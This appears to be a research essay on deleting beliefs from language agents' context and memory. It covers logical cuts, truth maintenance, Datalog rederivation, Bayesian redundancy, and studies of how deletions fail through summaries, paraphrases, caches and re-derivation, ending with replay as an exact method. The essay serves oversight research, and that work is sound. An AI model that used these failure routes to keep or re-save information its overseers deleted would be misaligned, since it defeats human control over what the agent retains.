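Listing the ground sets can be harder than choosing what to delete. If any 10 of 20 documents are enough to reveal a secret, there are 184,756 ground sets, but deleting any 11 documents keeps it hidden.

### When no cut exists

Suppose the overseer can delete only some of the agent's text. Let $T$ be all of the text, $E$ the editable part, and $B$ the background knowledge. Deleting a set $D$ of items in $E$ prevents the inference exactly when $D$ is a cut, meaning that it contains an item from every ground set. If $D$ misses a ground set, that set survives and, with $B$, still implies the belief. Conversely, if the belief still follows after the deletion, the remaining text must contain a smallest sufficient collection, which is a ground set that $D$ missed.

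So editing can succeed only if every ground set contains at least one editable item. Equivalently, it can succeed only if the largest possible edit would:

$$b \notin \mathrm{Cn}\big((T \setminus E) \cup B\big).$$

An overseer can therefore ask whether the belief would still follow if they deleted everything they could. If it would, no smaller edit will work, however clever.

Suppose the company publishes a list of its premises that the agent can look up. The overseer can then no longer remove N, so the only minimal cut left is {P, L}, which deletes the lease from the agent's files. If the agent can also read the lease in a public register, the overseer can't remove either member of {L, N}, and no deletion from the files can stop the agent from inferring the closure.

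Sometimes background knowledge alone implies the belief. If the model learned of the closure during training, the agent can infer it without any items. The only ground set is then the empty set, so no deletion can remove the belief. Logical truths can't be removed either in the theory of Alchourrón and colleagues, but here the fixed knowledge includes facts about the world as well as logic. In shielded contraction, some beliefs are not retractable, and trying to give one up changes nothing. An overseer has good reason to do the same and leave the paperwork in place, because deleting it would only make the agent less useful.

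### Programs that record their reasons

Computer scientists met the same problem in programs that reason from assumptions and sometimes have to withdraw one. Jon Doyle described truth maintenance systems in 1979 as a way to handle it. *An Assumption-Based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a problem solver that draws inferences and a truth maintenance system that records them. For each belief, the system stores its justifications, which are the sets of other beliefs from which the problem solver derived it. When someone withdraws an assumption, the system drops each belief that depended on it unless that belief has another intact justification.

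De Kleer's version also works out which sets of starting assumptions are enough to derive each belief, and lists them in the belief's label. According to TU Wien's lecture slides *Foundations of Data and Knowledge-based Systems*, a label must be sound, so that the belief follows from every set on it, and complete, so that every consistent set of assumptions that yields the belief contains one on the list. It must also be minimal, so that no set on it contains another. A full label for the closure in the Lyon agent would consist of the original sentence by itself, plus {M, P}, {L, N} and {P, N}. An overseer could work out the cuts from this list of ground sets, but compiling it can take a great deal of work. *The Computational Complexity of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems* (Provan, 1988) treats generating these minimal supports as one of two distinct problems that such a system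 solves.

The label is complete only with respect to the justifications the system has. The Lyon agent had not yet used the paperwork, so a truth maintenance system attached to the agent would have missed it, as a provenance log would. After the deletion, the system would have marked the closure as unsupported.

An overseer could instead let the agent reason, see which items it used, delete one of them, and repeat until the belief is gone. Suppose the agent first uses M and P, and the overseer deletes M. The agent then uses L and N, and the overseer deletes L. Finally the agent uses P and N, and the overseer deletes P. The belief is now gone, but deleting M was unnecessary, because deleting L and P would have been enough. Kernel contraction permits such unnecessary deletions, while partial meet contraction rules them out. The overseer can avoid them by restoring each deleted item in turn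 and deleting it again only if the belief comes back. This is safest on a copy of the agent, because the agent holds the belief in every round but the last and might act on it.

### Databases that put the fact back

A deductive database stores facts together with rules for deriving new ones, often written in a language called Datalog. To answer queries quickly, many compute all the derived facts in advance. When someone deletes a stored fact, the database then has to determine which derived facts to delete too. *A Differential Datalog Interpreter* (2023) notes that this is much more complicated than adding a fact, because a single fact may have several derivations.

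Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian (1993), in *Maintaining Views Incrementally*, gave two solutions. One counts the derivations of each fact and deletes the fact when the count reaches zero. At Lyon, the closure starts with four derivations, counting the original sentence. Deleting that sentence leaves three, deleting P leaves one, and deleting N leaves none. An overseer could use the count as a warning but not to work out what to delete, since the algorithm stores only the number of derivations.

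Counting works only if the rules are not recursive, meaning that no fact can help derive itself. Agents often break this condition. Suppose the agent inferred from the closure that Lyon will produce nothing from July and saved that as a note, and that N is the only company document it has. The note and N together imply the closure, and the closure implies the note. After the original sentence is deleted, the closure and the note each still have one derivation, so their counts stay at one and neither is removed.

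The other solution, delete-and-rederive, handles such loops. Hu, Motik and Horrocks (2017), in *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations*, set it out in three phases:

1. Overdeletion: the database deletes everything that depends on the removed fact, even if it might have other support.
2. Rederivation: for each fact it has just deleted, the database looks for another derivation among what is left, and restores the fact if it finds one.
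3. Insertion: it works out what follows from the restored facts and adds that too.

In the loop, overdeletion removes both the closure and the agent's note. Each is supported only through the other, so neither comes back. When all four items of paperwork are on file, the same procedure deletes the closure but then restores it, because M and P imply it. Any instructions that depended on the closure, such as holding July deliveries, are restored too.

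This is the correct result for the database. Hu and colleagues define the goal as the set of facts that follow from the explicit facts that remain after the update, which is what the database would hold if it had never contained the deleted fact. Delete-and-rederive therefore meets the twin standard by design, but it fails the absence standard whenever the deleted fact has another derivation. An overseer who needs absence could run the same search and delete an item from each derivation it finds, instead of restoring the fact.

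Even for databases, which have all their rules written down, checking for other derivations after a deletion can take much more computation than the original inferences. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the original inferences take a number of steps proportional to $n$, the size of the data, while the check takes a number proportional to $n^2$.

### Where the logic fits language agents badly

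A language agent misses many valid inferences, so a cut designed for a perfect reasoner may remove more than necessary. But the agent also makes invalid inferences. For example, it might infer the closure from M alone, which no logical cut would prevent. The ground sets that matter to an overseer are therefore the collections from which this particular agent would infer the belief, validly or not.

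The inferences are also uncertain, since a landlord can renew a lease and a company can stop production for a year and start again. The items make the closure more or less probable, so whether a set of them counts as a ground set depends on the probability the overseer will accept. If the overseer wants to keep the agent's probability below 10%, M alone might raise it above that limit, and then every cut has to include M.

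In everyday reasoning, where inference is uncertain, deleting a sentence can create a new conclusion. The argument for cuts relied on classical logic, where this never happens. Suppose the files also contained an old memo about a refit that would take Lyon out of production from July to October, with the staff working elsewhere until then. The memo explains both M and P, so while it is there the agent has less reason to infer a closure from them. An overseer who deletes every document about Lyon's summer plans except the ones the agent needs could remove the memo and so prompt the inference they were trying to prevent. A larger deletion is therefore not necessarily safer, and an overseer has to test what remains as a whole.

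The most serious problem is that nobody has a complete list of what a real agent could infer the belief from. The Lyon calculation began with four items and three rules, and the rest could be calculated from them. A real agent may have years of notes, and its background knowledge is whatever the model learned in training. If the overseer's list leaves out one ground set, the deletion can fail without any sign.

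A deletion that cuts every ground set on the overseer's list therefore blocks only those inferences, so it no longer guarantees success. Gaps in the list affect the evidence of failure much less. If anyone finds a sound way to infer the belief from what remains, the deletion fails against any agent that can make the same inference. Blocking two ground sets with no item in common, such as {M, P} and {L, N}, takes at least two deletions, and blocking $k$ such sets takes at least $k$. The condition on fixed text still holds in a slightly weaker form. If an agent would reach the belief even after the overseer had deleted everything editable, no deletion can help unless some of the retained text is evidence against the belief, as the refit memo was.

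Before trusting a deletion, an overseer can have a capable model search for inferences that would restore the belief. Each time the model finds one, the overseer can delete an item that the inference relies on. How strongly a failed search suggests that the belief will stay removed depends on how well the searching model reasons compared with the agent, and on whether it has the same background knowledge.

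## How redundant an agent's context is

An overseer who can't list every ground set can still estimate how much support a belief would keep after a deletion. An agent's text is redundant with respect to a belief to the extent that the text left after a deletion, together with background knowledge, still supports it. With $T$ for the text, $D$ for the deleted items and $B$ for background knowledge, a natural measure is the probability that a reader $r$ then gives to the belief $b$:

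$$p_r(b \mid T \setminus D,\ B).$$

The same files can be highly redundant about one belief and not at all about another. The Lyon agent might find the plant's address in forty emails and the name of its locksmith in only one. The measure also depends on which model reads the files, because two models can draw different conclusions from them.

### The Lyon clues as evidence

Each item of the Lyon paperwork makes it more likely that the plant is closing, but doesn't prove it. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much each item raises the odds of closure, which are the probability that the plant is closing divided by the probability that it isn't. Each item multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that item if the plant is closing divided by the probability of seeing it if the plant is staying open.

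Suppose that the agent, before reading anything about Lyon, gives a closure a probability of 1%, so that the odds are 1 to 99. Suppose also that each of the four clues (the staff transfers M, the end of the lease L, the lack of a new site N and the lack of planned output P) is six times likelier if the plant is closing. Finally, suppose that the clues are independent, meaning that once the agent knows whether the plant is closing, one clue gives it no further information about another. The odds are then

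$$\frac{1}{99} \times 6^4 = \frac{1296}{99} \approx 13.1,$$

which is a probability of about 93%.

| Clues deleted | Odds of closure | Probability of closure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1296 to 99 | 93% |
| One | 216 to 99 | 69% |
| Two | 36 to 99 | 27% |
| Three | 6 to 99 | 6% |
| All four | 1 to 99 | 1% |

With the delivery costs used earlier, the agent holds the order whenever the probability of a closure is above 10%. Deleting two clues leaves that probability at 27%, so the agent still writes to the supplier, and the overseer has to delete a third. Any two clues therefore form a ground set at the 10% threshold. If the overseer only needed the agent to think a closure less likely than not, any three clues would form a ground set and two deletions would be enough.

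The result also depends on the agent's starting probability. A model that learned in training about a wave of factory closures might start at 10%. One remaining clue would then raise the probability to 40%, and deleting all four clues would only lower it to 10%.

### When the clues are correlated

Staff transfers and a halt in production often go together at plants that stay open, because a refit causes both. Suppose M has a 60% chance of appearing if the plant is closing and a 10% chance if it isn't, and that the same is true of P. Among plants that stay open but have no planned output, however, the chance of staff transfers is 30%, since many of them are being refitted. Once the agent knows P, M is only twice as likely if the plant is closing as if it isn't ($0.6/0.3$), rather than six times as likely. All four clues now multiply the odds of a closure by $6 \times 2 \times 6 \times 6 =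 432$, which gives a probability of 81%.

The next table compares this case with the independent case and with an extreme case in which M and P always appear together, so P adds no information beyond M. L and N are independent in every case.

| Deleted | Independent clues | M and P partly correlated | M and P always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 81% | 69% |
| M | 69% | 69% | 69% |
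| L | 69% | 42% | 27% |
| M and P | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| L and N | 27% | 11% | 6% |

Correlation between clues lowers the agent's initial confidence, but it also makes some deletions nearly useless. If M and P always occur together, deleting M alone changes nothing. An overseer does better to delete independent clues than overlapping ones. In this case, deleting L and N brings the agent's confidence below the 10% limit, while deleting M and P leaves it at 27%.

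Dependence can also make clues stronger together than apart. Most companies with an open plant rent no new site in a given year, so N alone is weak evidence of a closure. But a plant that is losing its building usually needs a new site if it is to stay open. Suppose, with new figures for N, that N is certain if the plant is closing and has a 90% chance if it isn't, but only a 10% chance if the plant is staying open and its lease is ending. N alone then raises the probability of closure from 1% to 1.1%, L alone raises it to 6%, and together they raise it to 38%. Deleting one well-chosen clue from a set like this removes most of the support.

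### Repeated wording and independent evidence

The end of the lease might appear in the contract, an email to the landlord and a calendar entry copied from the contract. An ideal reader would treat all three as one clue, because once the reader has seen the first, a closure would not make the other two any more likely. The overseer must still delete all three to remove the clue. Repetition and independent evidence therefore both increase the number of deletions needed, but only independent evidence makes the belief more credible.

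Medical reviewers make the same distinction. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing clinical evidence, treats the study as the unit and links together multiple reports of the same trial.

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) formalize the distinction in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*. Each record that bears on a claim has a root, the process that generated its evidence. They call the number of records the presentation multiplicity and the number of distinct roots the epistemic multiplicity. A record's root depends on the claim, since two articles may share a measurement for one claim and have separate evidence for another. Separate roots can also be statistically dependent. For example, M and P come from different departments, but a refit could still explain both.

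Real models don't count roots reliably. Liu and colleagues took four 40-word passages from one document and gave them to a model as either one record or four, with the same words in the same order. Splitting the record shifted the model's preference between two fixed answers by 10 to 33 percentage points towards the one the passages supported. When the four passages came from four separate sources, merging them into one record reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points.

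Models seem better at noticing exact copies than reworded ones. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models strongly discount exact repetitions. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) reports that verbatim copies and paraphrases brought little gain in correct answers, while documents of different kinds brought a large one. Shared origin is harder to detect when the words differ. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), a filter that looked for new names and quotations caught most of one model's rewrites of news reports but only 17% of naturally occurring articles from the same source.

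An agent that overlooks the link between M and P will treat them as independent and reach 93% confidence instead of the correct 81%. Deleting a reworded duplicate may then lower its confidence, although an ideal reader's confidence would stay the same.

### What a reader of limited power can extract

By the standard measure in Shannon's information theory, an encrypted copy of the closure decision contains as much information about the closure as the plain text. A reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but an agent without the key would learn nothing from it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) opens with the example of encrypted messages and proposes a measure that depends on what the reader can compute.

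Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of prediction rules available to a reader, $X$ the text and $Y$ the fact to predict. The reader's remaining uncertainty, and the usable information in the text, are

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X).$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that rule $f$ gives to the true answer after reading the text, and $\varnothing$ means no text. The first quantity is the average surprise that remains when the reader uses its best available rule. The second is how much the text reduces that surprise. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

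These quantities are averages over many cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version for single cases, with language models as the readers. For a plant that really is closing, this version equals the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the text raised the reader's probability of closure. Four independent clues raise that probability from 1% to 93%, which is 6.5 bits. Deleting one clue leaves 6.1 bits, deleting two leaves 4.7, and deleting three leaves 2.5.

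A weaker model might never connect leases or site rentals with closures. On the same four items, deleting M takes it from 27% to 6%, but takes the stronger model only from 93% to 69%. An overseer who tested the deletion on the weaker model would think it had worked.

Processing a text can create usable information about a fact, even though it can't add Shannon information. Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example. An agent can do something similar by writing a note that puts the end of the lease and the lack of a new site in one sentence. The note adds nothing for an ideal reader, but a weak model that missed the inference when the two facts were in distant files may now make it. Memory systems routinely write such notes, so an agent's text can become more redundant about a belief without any new evidence.

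Xu and colleagues also prove that giving a reader more prediction rules never increases its remaining uncertainty. In practice, an upgraded model may lack some of the old model's skills, so overseers should treat this result as a tendency when comparing the two.

For checking a deletion, the remaining uncertainty is more useful than the difference. If a model learned of the closure in training, it still believes in the closure without the paperwork, but the paperwork contains no usable information for it because the model has no uncertainty to reduce. The difference is more useful for choosing what to delete. *Conditional probing* (2021) extends the measure to what a text adds for a reader who already has other information. In the partly correlated example, M adds a quarter of a bit to the other three clues, while L adds almost one bit.

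### What happens when engineers shorten an agent's history

Most measurements of real agent contexts come from attempts to cut costs. A coding agent sends its growing history back to the model at every step, so researchers shorten the history and check whether the agent still completes its tasks. Many researchers use SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects.

Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, read 100 histories from a leading coding agent and found three kinds of waste in almost all of them. Some of the waste was useless text, such as long lists of tests that had passed. Some was redundant, as when an edit repeated code the agent had already read, and some had expired, such as files the agent opened and ruled out while searching for a bug. Their system, AgentDiet, has a cheaper model rewrite each long step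 two steps later. It removed 69% to 77% of the text it processed.

In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler method, replacing every tool output more than ten turns old with a short placeholder and keeping all of the agent's reasoning and actions. Tool outputs made up about 84% of an average turn in their preliminary tests. Replacing old outputs cut costs by more than half in four of five set-ups.

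In *TraceLite*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined duplicated and expired text separately. About 42% of tool outputs shared at least one line with another output in the same history, but the median overlap between a pair was only 5.9% of their lines. To test for expired text, they told the agent where the faulty code was and left out the record of the search for it.

*Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison, with nearly 35,000 runs of three models under 65 ways of shortening the history. The table gives the results for one of the models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Terminal-Bench is a set of command-line tasks.

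| Study | Reduction | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, AgentDiet | 40% to 60% of input tokens | −1.0 to +2.0 points in four set-ups |
| Lindenbauer and colleagues, masking old outputs | 10% to 57% of cost | −4.0 to +2.8 points in five set-ups |
| Xiao and colleagues, omitting the search for the bug | 30% of input tokens | 77 to 78 of 100 tasks |
| Satish and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | roughly 30% to 60% of tokens | −11.0 to +0.7 points |
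| Satish and colleagues, Terminal-Bench | 60% to 75% of tokens for most methods | −5 to −13 points for 11 of 12 methods |

The four-point drop in Lindenbauer and colleagues' tests was statistically significant. Deployed products remove just as large a share of the context. Satish and colleagues cite a record of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions, in which the median compaction removed 72.8%.

### Why these savings are weak evidence of redundancy

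Text can be removable because it is irrelevant as well as because it repeats other text, so the experiments don't support the conclusion that about half of an agent's context duplicates the other half. If the Lyon agent's files include 5,000 lines of printer logs, deleting them makes the context much shorter but leaves every ground set for the closure intact. Conversely, a context in which every line is needed could still support the closure in three ways, if the agent needs the lease, the transfers and the production plan for different tasks.

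AgentDiet's control experiment shows that the totals are a poor measure of redundancy. When Xiao, Gao and colleagues deleted 75% of the processed text at random, the agent solved 64 of 100 tasks, compared with 65 for the unmodified agent. When they deleted all of the processed text, it still solved 58. But the system left short and recent steps intact, and the agent took about 13% more steps, partly because it made new tool calls to recover what it had lost. It could still find the bugs and the code in the repository. Satish and colleagues suspect that shortening did more harm on Terminal-Bench because agents there may depend more on earlier outputs that they can't reconstruct from code.

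The surviving information may also be derived from what the researchers removed. Masking old tool outputs leaves the agent's reasoning about them in place. If an old output contained a file path and the agent repeated it in its next thought, the path is still in the context after masking. This copy is not evidence that the agent had independent grounds for the path.

The number of tasks solved can also stay about the same while the agent loses information it needed. One method tested by Satish and colleagues solved 52 tasks, compared with 53 for the full context, but it failed eight of those 53 and solved seven others. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since they counted a task as solved when two of three attempts succeeded.

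The savings do show that an agent can often lose a great deal of old text and keep working, so an overseer may be able to delete generously without disrupting the agent's work. However, a method for saving tokens is designed to remove the text the agent needs least, while an overseer has to delete particular items, which the agent may need more. The Lyon agent, for example, needed M and L more than the printer logs.

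### Counting the grounds for a single belief

An experiment on redundancy has to follow a single fact, and *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) came close to doing this by accident. The paper's agent looks for the process that caused a fault in a computer, and its software cut off long tool outputs at a fixed length. The researchers reversed the order of the data so that the faulty process's name was cut from every list of processes the agent received. They expected accuracy to drop, but the agent named the process in 15 of 15 runs, because it was so active that it also came near the top of every table the agent computed for itself. Finding the name this way took more work, and the median number of tool calls rose from 53 to 76.

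In another recording, the culprit was quiet and there was no such second route to it. The agent succeeded in none of five runs with the cut and in three of six without it. These are few runs, but they fit the researchers' conclusion that a loss does harm only where no other route leads to the answer.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *One Fact, Many Places* that for 19.5% of 154 questions about long documents, a required fact also appeared outside the passage marked as its source. Two human reviewers found that the language model doing the annotation had missed some copies, and correcting for this raises the share to about a third. Yuan and colleagues then took questions that models had answered correctly and whose fact had a copy in the input. When they covered the marked passage, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct, compared with 20% to 53% when they covered every known copy.

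This is the closest to a count of grounds, but it covers documents instead of agents' memories. Yuan and colleagues also counted only passages that establish the fact on their own, leaving out those that support it only in combination, as M and P support the closure. *MiniVer-V* (2026) does consider combinations. For claims about short videos, annotators found that a smallest sufficient set contained 3.7 pieces of evidence on average, out of about 28. But they recorded only one such set per claim, and an overseer needs to know how many such sets exist. In *MemCut*, Zhang and colleagues planted about eight supporting messages for each secret, so their results can't show how many a natural memory would contain. As of late 2026, no published study appears to count the independent grounds for each belief in a working agent's context.

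Deleting one passage at a time would not produce the count. *ContextCite* (2024), which estimates how much each passage influenced an answer, acknowledges that when many passages contain the same information, the answer may not change until all of them are removed. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested single deletions as a way to tell whether a claim came from the supplied passages or from the model's own memory. The method scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

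A suitable measurement could build on the cuts described earlier:

1. Researchers sample beliefs from the memories of working agents, including the kinds that overseers want to delete.
2. They delete each belief's statements, copies and descendants, and ask the model about it with an empty memory to find out what its weights supply.
3. They group the remaining records by root, using logs of where each record came from as well as its wording.
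4. They ask the model how probable the belief is. If the answer is above the limit, they try removing each root in turn and put it back only if the probability falls below the limit without it. The roots still in place at the end form one ground set.
5. They delete that whole ground set, restore everything else, and repeat the search until the probability stays below the limit.

If the search finds $k$ ground sets with $m$ roots in total, the smallest cut has between $k$ and $m$ roots. Finding each ground set among 300 roots takes about 300 questions to the model, or several times that if its answers vary.

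The bounds assume that deleting evidence never makes the belief more probable, but deleting an exculpatory document like the refit memo would, so researchers would need to test some combinations directly. They would also need to cover an equal area of unrelated text, as Yuan and colleagues did, to check that the model had not just become worse at reading a damaged file. To test whether a model double-counts correlated records, they could follow *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), which compares models with exact probabilities at four levels of dependence. Because the count depends on which model reads the context, they would have to repeat it with the strongest model that might later run the agent.

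## Deleting from an agent's memory

To keep the Lyon closure out of an agent's memory, an overseer has to block every independent way the agent could infer it and find everything the agent wrote while it could see the deleted sentence. Most experiments on deletion from agent memory have studied these later writings, called descendants here. They have found that descendants are common, that ordinary deletion leaves them in place, and that more thorough methods can remove them but harm the rest of the memory. They provide much less evidence about what an agent can infer once the descendants are gone.

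### How one message spreads

Mem0 is an open-source memory program for agents. When new messages arrive, it gives them to a language model along with related memories and up to ten earlier messages. The model writes short facts or summaries to store, so it writes new memories partly from old ones.

*Forget the Lineage* used a similar process on five long two-person conversations, which totaled 2,795 turns in 128 sessions. After each session, a 1.5-billion-parameter model read the session and the three most similar earlier memories, then wrote a summary and up to eight facts. The model produced 967 derived memories.

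That is only about one memory for every three turns, but the model had an average of 167 turns in view when it wrote each one, counting those that reached it through earlier summaries. The average turn therefore had about 58 derived memories descending from it ($967 \times 167 / 2795 \approx 58$), and one turn had 234.

A memory can be derived from a conversation turn without containing anything from it. To see what spread, the researchers planted invented secrets in 35 turns, such as a new door code and the name of a building manager. The model copied the exact secret into a derived memory in 14 cases and at least mentioned its topic in 22. When a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, processed ten conversations, it copied 60 of 71 secrets exactly.

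Deleted text can also remain in storage. In a small test of mem0, the researchers searched for every memory about three secrets and deleted the matches. No live memory mentioned the secrets afterwards, but all three were still in mem0's files, partly because its delete operation writes the old text into a history table. An agent would not normally retrieve text from that table, so these copies matter less to what the agent believes than to whether someone who steals the files can read the secrets.

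Plans and caches also carry information forward. Yao and colleagues redacted the source of a fact at different points in an agent's session. Redaction worked if the agent had not yet written anything based on the fact. As the agent accumulated an answer, a plan and a summary based on it, the share of episodes in which the agent revealed the fact rose to between 33% and 97%.

The same team tried cutting only the fact's entries out of the KV cache. The agent still revealed the fact in up to 93% of episodes, because the model had computed later entries from context that included it. The cut also damaged the cache. The agent's tool use was less similar to that of the twin that never saw the fact than it was with no deletion.

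### Paris, after the user deletes it

Besides running the Copilot test described earlier, Ohrimenko tried to make ChatGPT and Gemini forget something in August 2026. She told ChatGPT a fact and then asked it to forget what she had said, but the fact came back in the next exchange.

In the test of Gemini, the user said "I live in Paris", then asked whether there was a river nearby, whether they could swim there and which museums to visit. The user then deleted the two exchanges that mentioned Paris. The remaining exchanges included a reply about swimming in the Seine and a list of museums headed by the Louvre. When the user asked for a job application paragraph that named their preferred city, Gemini named Paris.

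Gemini inferred the city from its own replies, which it had written because the user had said Paris. A twin that had never received that message would have had no reason to suggest the Louvre, and the user's location would not have helped because the test took place outside France. Gemini therefore inferred the belief from surviving descendants rather than re-deriving it.

The belief's return would have been re-derivation if the user had separately mentioned running beside the Seine. Ohrimenko uses a similar example to show a limit of her deletion method. A log of what was in the model's context when it wrote each reply does not connect the two messages, because the user wrote both.

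A short context doesn't prevent the problem either. In another example, the model received only the five most recent messages. The message about Paris was no longer in its context when it answered the last question, but one of its earlier replies still contained the information, so the new reply revealed the city.

Each of these is a single demonstration. Together they show that deletion can fail in products people use, but they don't show how often.

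### Pairs of agents that differ in one message

*AfterDeleteBench* tests agents in pairs to separate what an agent keeps after a deletion from what it could have guessed. One agent receives a message containing an invented code, and its memory program combines the stored messages into a summary. The program then deletes the message but leaves the summary. The other agent goes through the same steps with a neutral message instead. The experimenters ask both agents for the code and subtract the unexposed agent's success rate from the exposed agent's.

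An agent using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, produced the code in 136 of 200 cases when asked one direct question. The never-exposed agent never produced it, so the difference in rates was 0.68, with a 95% interval from 0.615 to 0.745. When the memory held only the original messages and no summary, deleting the message left nothing to recover.

The summary repeated the stored messages word for word, so the model was reading a copy that the deletion had missed. The average also hides a sharp difference between four kinds of case:

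| How the memory presented the code | Codes recovered after deletion |
|---|---|
| One message stated it | 48 of 50 |
| Several messages restated it | 38 of 50 |
| Related clues accompanied it | 50 of 50 |
| Separate messages carried its parts | 0 of 50 |

Inference from the clues alone does not explain the perfect score for codes with related clues. Both agents in a pair had the same background records, but the never-exposed agents, which lacked the summary, recovered none of these codes.

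When the parts of the code came in separate messages, the agent never gave the full code under any of the experimenters' eight questioning strategies. The experimenters warn against concluding that models can't combine parts. The experiment described earlier supports the warning. In that experiment, each part had a label and the rule for joining them was public, and models rebuilt 62% to 99% of codes from three separate parts. No model rebuilt a full code when one part was missing. The three parts were the only ground set for the code, so removing one of them was a cut.

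The failed and successful experiments differed in several ways, including the labels and the stated rule, so they don't show which difference mattered. An agent's failure to rebuild a belief therefore gives an overseer weak evidence that it can't. The agent may succeed when given the same information in a more convenient form.

Scoring can also hide a failed deletion. When the experimenters reused their original answer format with two other models, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-medium, both scored zero. But in one set of 104 replies from each model, Mistral had stated the code 77 times and Phi-3 78 times, in a part of the reply that the scoring program ignored. An overseer who tests a deletion should therefore keep and search the full replies.

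An agent that recovers a secret can save it again. Of 76 codes that Qwen had recovered, it could repeat 64 in a fresh session from the leftover records alone. When the experimenters let it write the recovered codes to memory, it repeated all 76. The other two models showed no consistent increase. A filter that blocked the write prevented a new copy, but it could not undo the first disclosure or remove the summary. The Lyon agent could likewise save its re-derived belief that the plant is closing, and it would then no longer need to infer this from the lease and the lack of a new site.

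### Replaying a session without the deleted item

Yao and colleagues turn the twin standard into an equation. Let $R_t$ be the agent's whole working state after step $t$, including its context, notes, pending plans and KV cache. Let $o_t$ be whatever arrives from outside at that step, such as an email or a tool's output. If the agent behaves deterministically, its state follows the rule

$$R_t = F(R_{t-1}, o_t; \theta),$$

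where $F$ stands for the model and the program around it, and $\theta$ for the model's weights. The unwanted item $z$ first arrives at step $\tau$, and the session has reached step $T$. The twin starts in the same state and receives the same observations, except that $z$ is missing from $o_\tau$. Writing the twin's states as $R_t^{-z}$, a forgetting method $U$ is exact if

$$U(R_T, z) = R_T^{-z}.$$

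If the model samples its words at random, even identical agents can write different things. In that case, the definition requires only that the two agents' probabilities of future behaviour differ by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$.

Suppose the Lyon agent's session has $T = 10$ steps, and the email with the closure sentence arrives at step $\tau = 7$. Two lemmas establish how much of the session an overseer can keep.

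The agent and its twin are in the same state after each of steps 1 to 6, by the shared-prefix lemma, so the overseer can keep all six steps. They can't diverge before the sentence arrives, because they start in the same state, apply the same rule and receive the same observations until then.

The taint lemma concerns every step from step 7 onwards, because each starts from a state that the sentence may have influenced. At step 8 the agent might have written a note about printer toner that the twin would have written too. But unless someone can show which parts of its state the agent used, nobody can certify that the note is independent of the sentence, so the overseer has to treat the note as contaminated.

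Replay restores the state after step 6, removes the sentence from the email, and runs steps 7, 8, 9 and 10 again. The number of recomputed steps is

$$T - \tau + 1 = 10 - 7 + 1 = 4.$$

In the worst case, no exact method can use fewer steps than replay, because none of the stored states from step 7 onwards matches the twin's and each application of $F$ produces only the twin's next state. Starting over would take ten steps. Replay saves the most work when the overseer finds the problem soon after it arrives. If the session had reached step 100 before anyone noticed the sentence, replay would take 94 steps.

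The proof assumes that the model's random choices are fixed, that everything arriving after the deleted item is what the twin would have received, and that the agent has taken no outside action that the overseer can't reverse. During the replay, the program simulates actions with outside effects so that the agent doesn't send the same message twice.

### Comparing the ways to forget

Yao and colleagues compared replay with simpler methods on 280 scripted episodes from three public test sets, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B. The items to forget were facts from memory, identifiers returned by tools, and details from office, banking and travel tasks. They also ran the test described earlier, in which a user rules out one of two similar providers and then withdraws that preference.

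In the table, three figures in one cell refer to the three test sets in that order.

| Method | Reveals the item in an ordinary task | Reveals it under at least one of six probes | Avoids the provider once ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86%, 100%, 97% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% |
| Delete the memory record | 86%, 100%, 97% | Not reported | 100% |
| Tell the agent to forget | 38%, 72%, 0% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% |
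| Redact the source, keep the agent's notes | 84%, 94%, 39% | 80%, 97%, 73% | 80% |
| Redact the exact words everywhere | 0%, 0%, 0% | Not reported | 100% |
| Delete the source and all descendants | 0%, 0%, 0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Replay | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 32% |
| Start again without the item | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 32% |

Deleting the memory record made no difference, because the item was still in the agent's answers, summaries, plans and cache from the session. On one test set, telling the agent to forget the item appeared to work perfectly in ordinary tasks, but only because those tasks never required it.

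In the provider test, after the experimenters redacted the source, the agent still acted in line with the withdrawn preference in 80% of episodes and never mentioned the reason. The twin did so in 32% of episodes, so the leftover influence was about 48 percentage points.

Redacting the exact words everywhere was even less effective in this test, although it had stopped every leak in the ordinary tasks, because the model had paraphrased the preference in its notes. When the experimenters added the ruled-out brand to the list of words to remove, the rate dropped to 35%, close to the twin's. So redaction can work if the overseer knows every form the belief has taken, which is plausible for a bank account number but much less so for a preference or a plan.

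Deleting the source and all its descendants also prevented the agent from revealing the item, but the agent lost summaries and plans that the twin would still have had in some form. Its next actions differed from the twin's by 0.22 on the experimenters' measure, compared with 0 for replay and 0.37 for doing nothing.

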